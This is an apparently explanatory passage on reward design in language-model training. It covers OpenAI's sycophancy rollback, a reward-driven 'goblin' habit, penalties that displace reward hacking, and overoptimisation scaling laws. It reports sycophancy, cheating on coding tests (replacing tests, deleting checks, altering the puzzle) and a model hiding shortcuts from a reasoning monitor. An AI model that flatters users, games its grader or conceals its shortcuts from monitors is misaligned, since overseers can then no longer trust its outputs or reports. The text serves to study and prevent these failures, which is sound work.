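### Undoing the update

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the update had gone wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Neither step involved changing a reward or retraining the model.

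The rollback was also incomplete. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI used the reward to correct sycophancy in GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations typical of ChatGPT, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward in training. The system card adds that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does.

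On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. It therefore still occurred at between a quarter and a third of the earlier rate.

However, GPT-5 was a new model, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the sycophancy reward. The fixed test might also overstate the improvement if OpenAI used the same grader for the test and the reward, which the system card does not rule out. The figures from real users are stronger evidence because they come from a random sample of ordinary conversations, though OpenAI called them preliminary.

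Some users disliked the result because they found GPT-5 colder. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that stops training on a thumbs signal still has other reasons to please its users.

In its first explanation of the April update, OpenAI had also promised to let users choose among several personalities. Training the model for one of these, Nerdy, led to the goblins.

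### A reward for sounding nerdy

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company looked into the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not give the rates themselves, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

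Mentions of the creatures became much more common a few months later, with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that most of them came from the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

Some of that difference came from the system prompt for the Nerdy personality, which told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Those instructions would encourage odd metaphors in any model, so OpenAI examined the rewards used in training. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with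 those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much reward mentioning a goblin added, which may have been small. Suppose, as another invented example, that mentioning a goblin adds 0.05 to an answer's reward and that β is also 0.05. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a goblin by 2.72. For a rare word, that means a rise of about 170%, from a preference too slight for anyone to notice when reading individual scores.

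OpenAI's comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or something else in the same answers. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have scored that playfulness highly. Training would have made goblins more common in either case, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always on the right.

The reward probably strengthened an existing habit. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a linguist's blog, reports finding "gremlin" in the writer's own chats from November 2024 and "goblin" from March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. The post suggests the habit came from Tumblr, a social network whose users often call themselves goblins and whose parent company reportedly agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI train on its data. One person's chats are weak evidence, but OpenAI also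 says the pattern may have started before it noticed. An earlier origin would also explain why the model's answers already contained goblins for the reward to reinforce.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with that personality. To check whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% of the others. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training.

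The parallel rise does not prove this on its own. Another reward, or a change in the training data, could have made goblins more common everywhere, which would also have raised the two rates together. The case for spillover depends on both this evidence and the comparison of rewards, in which the Nerdy signal stood out. As with the flattery, OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the suspect reward.

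The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. If a playful answer that mentions a goblin earns a high reward, it may end up among the examples, and the next round of training then teaches the model to imitate it. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of those answers may become examples too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many answers containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

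Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using the same system prompt for every example, and then tested the models under that prompt and others. When they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others.

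How widely a behaviour spread depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with 15 prompts, four behaviours and two models, and measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state without special instructions. The closer the activity stayed to that state, the more widely the behaviour tended to spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Meta's Llama 3.1. Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour everywhere. Training alters that persona when the prompt is bland, but if the prompt gives the model a distinctive role, training mostly alters how it behaves in that role.

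By this account, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed mostly within that personality. A model trained to mention goblins did so about 62 percentage points more often under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, than under other prompts. OpenAI's figures are compatible with this account. Goblins remained far more common in Nerdy responses, but the other responses made up 97.5% of the total, so even a low rate of mentions in them produced a third of all the mentions.

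Earlier training can make a habit learned under one prompt spread more to others. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts. The difference in sycophancy between the training prompt and the rest was only 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 for a model without the goblin training. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit learned in one role may spread further in them than we would expect from a single experiment.

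The goblin experiments taught the habit by example, so they test the fine-tuning part of OpenAI's explanation and not the reward. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. The model learned to supply an empty test, and this behaviour spread undiminished from the training prompt to others. It supplied an empty test with a wrong solution in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that expressly forbade this.

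A KL penalty applied only to the model's behaviour without a system prompt prevented most of the spread. In the fine-tuning experiment, it cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. This drop is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because OpenAI had stopped giving the model the prompt under which most of the goblins appeared and had not retrained it.

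For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. It needed to do both because fine-tuning on those examples would have kept teaching the habit, and the reward could have brought it back after filtering.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction covered only Codex. LM Arena, a site that compares models' answers, ran GPT-5.5 without it and confirmed the rise in creature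 words from its own traffic.

OpenAI's April 2026 account describes the corrected training but gives no goblin rate for a model trained that way. The case is therefore strong evidence that a reward can spread an unwanted habit, but much weaker evidence about how fully the habit disappears when the reward is removed.

### Three sources of delay

Fixing a fault through the reward takes time because someone has to notice the fault, someone has to find its cause, and the company then has to train a model with the new reward. The two cases differed most in how long it took to find the cause.

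| | Flattery | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | About three days after the release began | November 2025, though the words had appeared in some chats up to a year earlier |
| Finding the cause | A provisional explanation within about a week | Four to five months |
| Retraining | August 2025, more than three months after the release | Too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training |

The flattery was easy to notice because it was obvious and affected the default model of a service with 500 million weekly users. But the three days are counted from the April update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The goblins were harder to notice because a single one could seem charming, and no test score fell as they became more common.

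OpenAI found the cause of the flattery more quickly because it had just made a known set of changes it could check. Mentions of goblins increased over several model releases, and the company had to search its rewards for one that favoured them. It didn't know where to look until the Nerdy figures came in.

People outside the company had even less information. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the days before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of tests on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The post argues that a habit caused by training on human feedback should have shown up in simple questions, and so treats these results as evidence against theories that blamed such training. But a reader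 who had asked the same model for a wry sense of humour, and told it that the goblins were welcome, was getting them in every other reply. Short factual prompts were a poor test for the habit because it came from rewarding playfulness.

Developers can't begin retraining until they know the cause, and a model already in training continues with the old rewards and data unless they restart it. Meanwhile, they can change the prompt, as OpenAI did in both cases. This leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it still has the tendency. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction suppressing goblins, for users who wanted them back.

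## Why penalising a fault can move it elsewhere

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by removing the reward that had encouraged them. Developers can't do that when the fault comes from a reward they need. A model that is learning to program has to be rewarded for passing tests, even if it sometimes passes them by cheating. Developers can instead keep the reward and add a penalty. A detector, which is a program or a second model, flags rollouts that contain unwanted behaviour, and the training program subtracts points from each of them.

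The penalty lowers the reward only for what the detector catches. A form of the fault that the detector misses still gets the same reward as before. If that reward is higher than an honest attempt gets, the policy gradient will strengthen that form, and the fault will shift to it.

### A penalty with a gap in it

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters, on simple questions such as the colour of a banana. A right answer earned 1 point. On questions about colour, the model also earned 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". This bonus represented the accidental bonuses in real rewards. A detector recognised all of these words except "indeed".

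| Answer | Reward before any penalty | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes |

Without a penalty, the model often used both "actually" and "indeed". When Ward and colleagues penalised the flagged answers, it settled on "indeed" and used it consistently.

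The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why penalising a fault can move it elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose the model starts out giving the plain answer 90% of the time, saying "actually" 8% of the time and "indeed" 2% of the time, and that the penalty's weight, β, is 0.02.

| Penalty on "actually" | Plain answer | "Actually" | "Indeed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 19% |
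| 0.1 | 23% | 2% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| 1 | 23% | 0% | 77% |

A penalty of 0.1 nearly eliminates "actually", even though it only cancels the bonus for the word. Raising the penalty further achieves almost nothing, because the model has stopped producing the answers it applies to. An answer with "indeed" still earns 0.1 more than the plain answer, whatever the penalty on "actually". A developer who counts only flagged answers sees a fall from 75% to zero, but the share of answers with one of the two words falls only from 94% to 77%.

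The penalty also makes early training reinforce "indeed" more strongly. In the same example, the average reward starts at 1.01, so an answer with "indeed" is 0.09 above average. A penalty of 1 on "actually" lowers the average to 0.93, which puts "indeed" 0.17 above it. The plain answer also moves from just below average to 0.07 above, but its reward is always 0.1 lower than that of "indeed".

Developers can also discard the flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. Ward and colleagues tried this in six small tasks, including the one about colours. Like a penalty, it nearly eliminated the forms of cheating that the detector could recognise but left high rates of those it could not.

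### Three ways to cheat at a number puzzle

Ward and colleagues also tested a penalty on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with a puzzle called Countdown. The player has to combine a set of whole numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, the player could answer 3 × 5 + 7.

The model had to return two pieces of code, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It earned the full reward if its solution passed the test it had returned. There were three ways to exploit this:

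- replace the test with one that always passes
- delete the part of the test that checks whether each number appears exactly once
- change the numbers in the puzzle to make an easier one, then solve that.

The researchers measured the true reward by running each solution against a separate copy of the test that the model could not edit. The detector caught every case of the first cheat and no cases of the other two.

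Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on examples that included some cheating, so there would be cheats for the reward to reinforce. It then cheated in 4.7% of attempts. It replaced the test in 2.0%, deleted the check in 1.6% and changed the puzzle in 0.8%.

When Ward and colleagues trained this model without a penalty, it learned to replace the test in most of its attempts. In two of the three runs, it also became much worse at solving the puzzle honestly. With the penalty, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of its attempts. The researchers tried several penalty sizes and saw a similar pattern each time.

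The penalty reduced cheating overall, from more than half of attempts to about a quarter. But that was still more than five times the rate before reinforcement learning, and all the remaining cheating was of a kind the detector could not identify. A developer with only that detector would have recorded no cheating, and Ward and colleagues warn that such a developer might well conclude that the model did not cheat.

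Penalising the first cheat, replacing the test, probably led to the second, deleting the check. While most attempts earned full marks by replacing the test, deleting the check could earn no more, so it had little or no advantage. Once the penalty had removed those attempts, the average reward fell and deleting the check earned more than the average. Deleting the check had started out twice as common as changing the puzzle, which may be why training settled on it, since the policy gradient changes the probability of likelier answers faster.

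These experiments show how displacement happens, but Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which a penalty would fail, and they did not measure how common such cases are in practice. Their detectors were also simple rules with one clear blind spot each. The paper's remedy, gradient routing, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the detector to decide which parts of the network learn from a rollout.

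### When a penalty works

A penalty can succeed if cheating earns less on average than an honest attempt. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) calculated both averages for a task in which Qwen3-4B wrote programs. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests.

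They simulated a 90%-accurate detector by randomly flipping 10% of the correct labels ("cheating" or "not cheating"). With this detector, the expected reward was about 0.8 points for a cheating attempt and about 1.25 for an honest one. The figure for honest attempts assumes that the model solved about 35% of the problems, its average when cheating began to take over.

Both figures fit a penalty of 3 points for each flag. A cheat earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them 90% of the time, which leaves 0.8. An honest attempt averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55, and false alarms cost it another 0.3. In general, honest attempts earn more when

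penalty × (share of cheats flagged − share of honest attempts flagged) > extra reward from cheating

Here the left side is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 and the right side is 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95. The table extends the calculation to less accurate detectors.

| Detector accuracy | Average for cheating | Average for an honest attempt | Smallest penalty that would make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
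| 80% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | None |

With a penalty of 3, the detector has to be at least 82.5% accurate. A 50%-accurate detector is useless at any penalty because it flags honest attempts as often as cheats. Wong and colleagues repeated the experiments ten times with different random seeds and found that more accurate simulated detectors led to less cheating and better programming.

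The same rule explains why the size of the penalty made so little difference in the number puzzle. The detector never flagged a deleted check, so the bracket for that cheat was zero, and multiplying it by a larger penalty still gave zero. A larger penalty can compensate for a detector that makes random mistakes, but not for one that always misses the same cheat.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. Suppose a detector always flags one kind of cheat, which makes up 90% of a model's cheats, and never flags the other kind. Before training, the detector catches 90% of cheats, just like the simulated detector. If training shifts the model entirely to the second kind, the detector catches none. In the experiments, real detectors did worse than simulated ones with the same or lower accuracy. Wong and colleagues therefore conclude that accuracy measured before training is a poor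 guide to how well a detector will work during training.

They also found that heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the detector. Developers who respond to every remaining fault by increasing the penalty may therefore make the next fault harder to find.

Making the task easier also reduces the incentive to cheat. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training reduced cheating, both with and without a detector. In the programming task, the average extra reward from cheating is 3 points multiplied by the share of problems the model fails. That is 1.95 points at a 35% success rate and 0.6 at 80%. With the 90%-accurate detector and a penalty of 3 points, honest attempts receive more reward on average than cheating if the model solves over 20% of the problems.

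However, that 20% is an average across problems, and GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt still earns only about 0.2 points and a cheat earns 0.8, so training favours the cheat even when honest attempts earn more reward overall. Easier problems give the model more cases in which honest work earns more. Since one set of weights handles every problem, the habit of working honestly may then carry over to harder ones. But developers can't rely on easy problems alone, because the model learns nothing from a problem it solves every time, as all its attempts earn the same reward.

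Wong and colleagues also applied these lessons to a medical chatbot that could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and to a model writing biographies that could gain reward by inventing facts. Some of the improved penalties brought the fault back down to its level before training, so penalising a fault does not always move it elsewhere.

### A penalty on written reasoning

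Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its result. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes a frontier training run in which an ordinary language model that read the reasoning was very effective at spotting reward hacking.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally penalised any reasoning that mentioned a shortcut. The run was small and was not part of any production model. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

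During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, so it helps to convert them to counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features means it took 126 at the end.

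| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled, while the number of openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even as the fault became more common.

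As in the banana example, the penalty lowered the reward for discussing a shortcut but not for taking one, so a rollout that took a shortcut without discussing it lost no points.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less. The penalty isn't needed to explain why the shortcuts themselves increased, since training ordinarily makes a shortcut more common if it earns reward.

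Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Once a measure becomes part of the reward, training pushes the model to score well on it, and a good score no longer shows that the fault has gone. The same problem weakened OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o.

Developers therefore need to keep at least one measure out of the reward. In the number puzzle, that measure was the researchers' own copy of the test, and in Google's run it was the features of the finished solutions. The measure also has to cover the whole fault. In the number puzzle, an accurate count of replaced tests would still have missed all the cheating that remained.

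The drawback of keeping a measure out of the reward is that developers can't simply penalise the faults it flags. They have to find out why a fault earns reward and change the cause.

### Paying for style only when the answer is right

Some faults raise the reward because of how developers combine its parts. The simplest way is to add them up, for example one score for correctness and another for style or good method. A wrong answer can still earn points for being well presented. Giving style less weight reduces those points but doesn't remove them.

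A correctness-gated reward pays for style only if the answer is right. With correctness scored as 1 or 0, style scored from 0 to 1 and a weight *w* on style, the two forms are

added: correctness + *w* × style

gated: correctness × (1 + *w* × style)

Suppose a model can answer in three ways. A careful, plain answer is right 60% of the time and scores 0.2 for style. A polished answer is right 40% of the time and scores 0.9. An empty answer also scores 0.9 for style but is never right. The table gives the average reward for each.

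| Weight on style | Added: careful / polished / empty | Gated: careful / polished / empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.47 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 / 0.85 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.58 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 1.30 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0 |

If the reward adds the parts, the polished answer overtakes the careful one at a weight of about 0.29, and at a weight of 1 even the empty answer scores higher than the careful one. With the gate, the empty answer scores zero at any weight, and the polished answer overtakes the careful one only at a weight of about 0.83. This supports the view that the form of a reward can matter more than its weights. But the weights still matter, since a large enough bonus will favour polish over accuracy even with the gate.

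The medical task that Wong and colleagues used shows the drawback of rewarding a wrong answer. The model earned 1 point if its answer agreed with a physician's reference answer, and half a point if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. The patient's suggestion was right in half the cases, so a model that always agreed with the patient would average 0.75. A model that ignored the suggestion would have to be right about 75% of the time to do as well. Without the half-point, always agreeing would average only 0.5.

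Little direct evidence supports gating. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) advises developers to gate the reward on correctness when a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts. The book describes training runs on one or a few graphics processors, including a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Its advice on gating draws on work with a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose reward had five parts.

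Verma does not recommend dropping the other components. The book reports that training collapsed with a reward for accuracy alone but not with the multi-part reward, and that without rewards for good behaviour the agent called its search tool far too often. But these are one developer's results with small models, and Verma describes some of the evidence for the recipe as partial or still open.

Two of the experiments on abstention and confidence offer indirect support for gating. Sahoo and Shenk's model became nearly useless when trained with a reward for legal style that ignored its answers. A gate would have given no reward to replies without a right answer, but they did not test one. Damani and colleagues proved that whether a model gains by deliberately answering wrongly can depend on the form of the reward. Their reward was a sum, so their result supports careful reward design more than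 it supports gating.

A gate also has no effect on faults in correct answers. In the colour task, it would reduce the reward for "A banana is actually green" from 0.1 to zero, but "A banana is indeed yellow" would still get 1.1. A correct answer that mentions a goblin unnecessarily would also keep its bonus.

A gate also can't be more reliable than the check it depends on. In the number puzzle, the whole reward depended on passing a test, with no bonus for style. The model still learned to cheat because it could edit the test.

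Gating can slow learning as well. If a model gets all eight attempts at a problem wrong, a gated reward gives every attempt zero, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to train on. A reward added regardless of correctness could still favour the attempts that used a better method, such as searching for a source before answering, and a weak model may need that help before it can get anything right. Also, on many tasks, such as criticising a business plan, no program can check whether the answer is correct, so a gate has to rely on another model's judgement.

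## Why a repaired reward can fail under longer training

A reward repaired with a penalty, a gate or new comparisons is still a proxy, and longer training can lead the model to answers that the repaired reward scores wrongly. Behaviour can therefore improve after a repair and then get worse, even if the reward stays the same.

### What it would take for a proxy to be safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "unhackable" if changing the policy to raise the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. The pair is hackable if even one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward.

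Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A higher proxy reward then means that at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which at least offsets the loss if the kitchen is left dirty.

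A proxy reward that never ranks a worse robot above a better one when their behaviour is fixed can do so when they act randomly. Suppose the owner values a clean attic and a clean kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic averages 1 point on the proxy and 1 for the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner, so the proxy gives the higher score to the robot that is worse for the owner.

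The coin toss has this effect because expected reward is linear. It is the sum of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action, so a blend of two policies earns the same blend of their rewards. We can picture policies as points on a map and each reward as a slope that rises steadily in one direction. Unless both slopes rise in exactly the same direction or one of them is flat, from any point not on the map's edge there is a step that goes up one slope and down the other.

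The resulting theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions according to probabilities. Over this set, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) A constant reward can't train anything, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly has no errors to exploit, so every useful but imperfect proxy is hackable.

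The result is weaker for a finite set of policies, because the proxy can be wrong about changes in behaviour that switching between those policies never produces. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Excluding only the policies with low proxy reward, or only the very random ones, doesn't help, because the remaining policies can still vary in every direction. A language model is closer to this case than to a finite set, because it samples its words from probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts.

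The theorem covers only finite environments, and it doesn't predict that training will go wrong. Its definition counts pairs of policies that training may never reach, and treats a trivial loss the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, and conclude that developers have to prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Experiments are needed to find out how much optimisation is too much.

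### The rise and fall of the true reward

The classic measurement of this failure comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 series to score well on a proxy, and tracked how the large reward model scored its answers. The true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

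For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve:

true reward = *d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant *a* controls the early gains, and *b* controls how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them.

The slope of the curve is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*. At the peak the slope is zero, so log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, which means

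*d* at the peak = *e* to the power of (*a*/*b* − 1)

At its peak, the true reward is *b* × *d*. It falls back to its starting level when log *d* = *a*/*b*, where *d* is 2.72 times its value at the peak.

When Gao and colleagues used larger reward models, *a* stayed about the same and *b* fell. A repaired reward can be modelled the same way, with a lower *b*. The table uses invented constants to compare an original reward (*b* = 0.4) with a repaired one (*b* = 0.35), with *a* = 1 for both.

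| KL divergence from the starting model | True reward, original | True reward, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 (peak) |
| 148 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 303 | −2.49 | 0 |

The repair doubles the KL divergence at which the true reward peaks and raises the peak by a quarter, but the true reward still declines after that. Early on, at a divergence of 4, the two rewards differ by only about 5%, and neither value indicates that the decline will follow.

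In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping early. Training settled sooner, but the true reward at any given distance from the starting model was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also note that the formula probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Later work found the same pattern in newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula to methods that train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the peak is better established than the exact formula. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions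 for a turning point in the true reward when a model draws several answers and a proxy selects among them. It also lists the reverse case, in which the true reward falls before it rises.

More data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence from the starting model or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, increasing it further risks over-optimisation without adding to the achievable gain. They tested reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

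The formula fitted their measurements closely, although the plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new policy, and they too used a large reward model in place of people. Repeatedly collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model has a similar limit. It slows over-optimisation, but each round gains less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

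### Repairing a reward between training runs

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces preference-based reward repair, a method for correcting a hand-written reward. The method trains a policy on the original reward and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. From these preferences it learns a correction to add to the original reward. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

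The correction is designed to leave both scores alone if the original reward ranked a pair of behaviours correctly. If the ranking was wrong, the correction favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, because raising it would encourage the next policy to copy the reference policy. In a toy garden where the agent was supposed to water every tomato, an agent trained without this restriction went to the few tomatoes that the reference policy watered and did not explore the rest.

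The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, none of which involved a language model. In the pandemic task, the original reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules in place when infections were low. In the glucose task, a policy gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the original reward weighted treatment cost so heavily that the policy harmed the patient's health. The other tasks were the tomato garden and a motorway where self-driving cars learned to block the slip road. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with 6,241 comparisons per round for the pandemic task and 1,521 for the glucose task.

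Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with learning a reward from scratch, with other ways of correcting the original reward, and with keeping the policy close to the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, their method beat all of these in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the traffic task.

They then trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The pandemic policy improved further, and the traffic policy did at least as well as before. The glucose policy came close to the best achievable performance and then got worse. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

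Their theory may explain why the extra steps matter. They prove that, under idealised assumptions such as error-free preferences, a policy that has stopped changing between rounds performs at least as well as the reference policy. At that point the repaired reward is unhackable as Skalse and colleagues define it, but only over two policies, the trained one and the reference. Longer training produces a different policy, which the result doesn't cover. The glucose policy probably reached behaviour that had not appeared in any comparison.

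### Repairing a reward while training continues

Developers can also keep correcting the reward during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Dynalize, that does this. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts and their scores from the reward model. It looks for recurring flaws in the answers that scored above average, and may add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every rollout against the list and subtracts 0.5 points for each penalty that applies. The system drops a penalty once no sampled rollout triggers it.

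Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. For comparison, they trained the same model on the reward model alone. They estimated the true reward with outside benchmarks, which score counselling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

| | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
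| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

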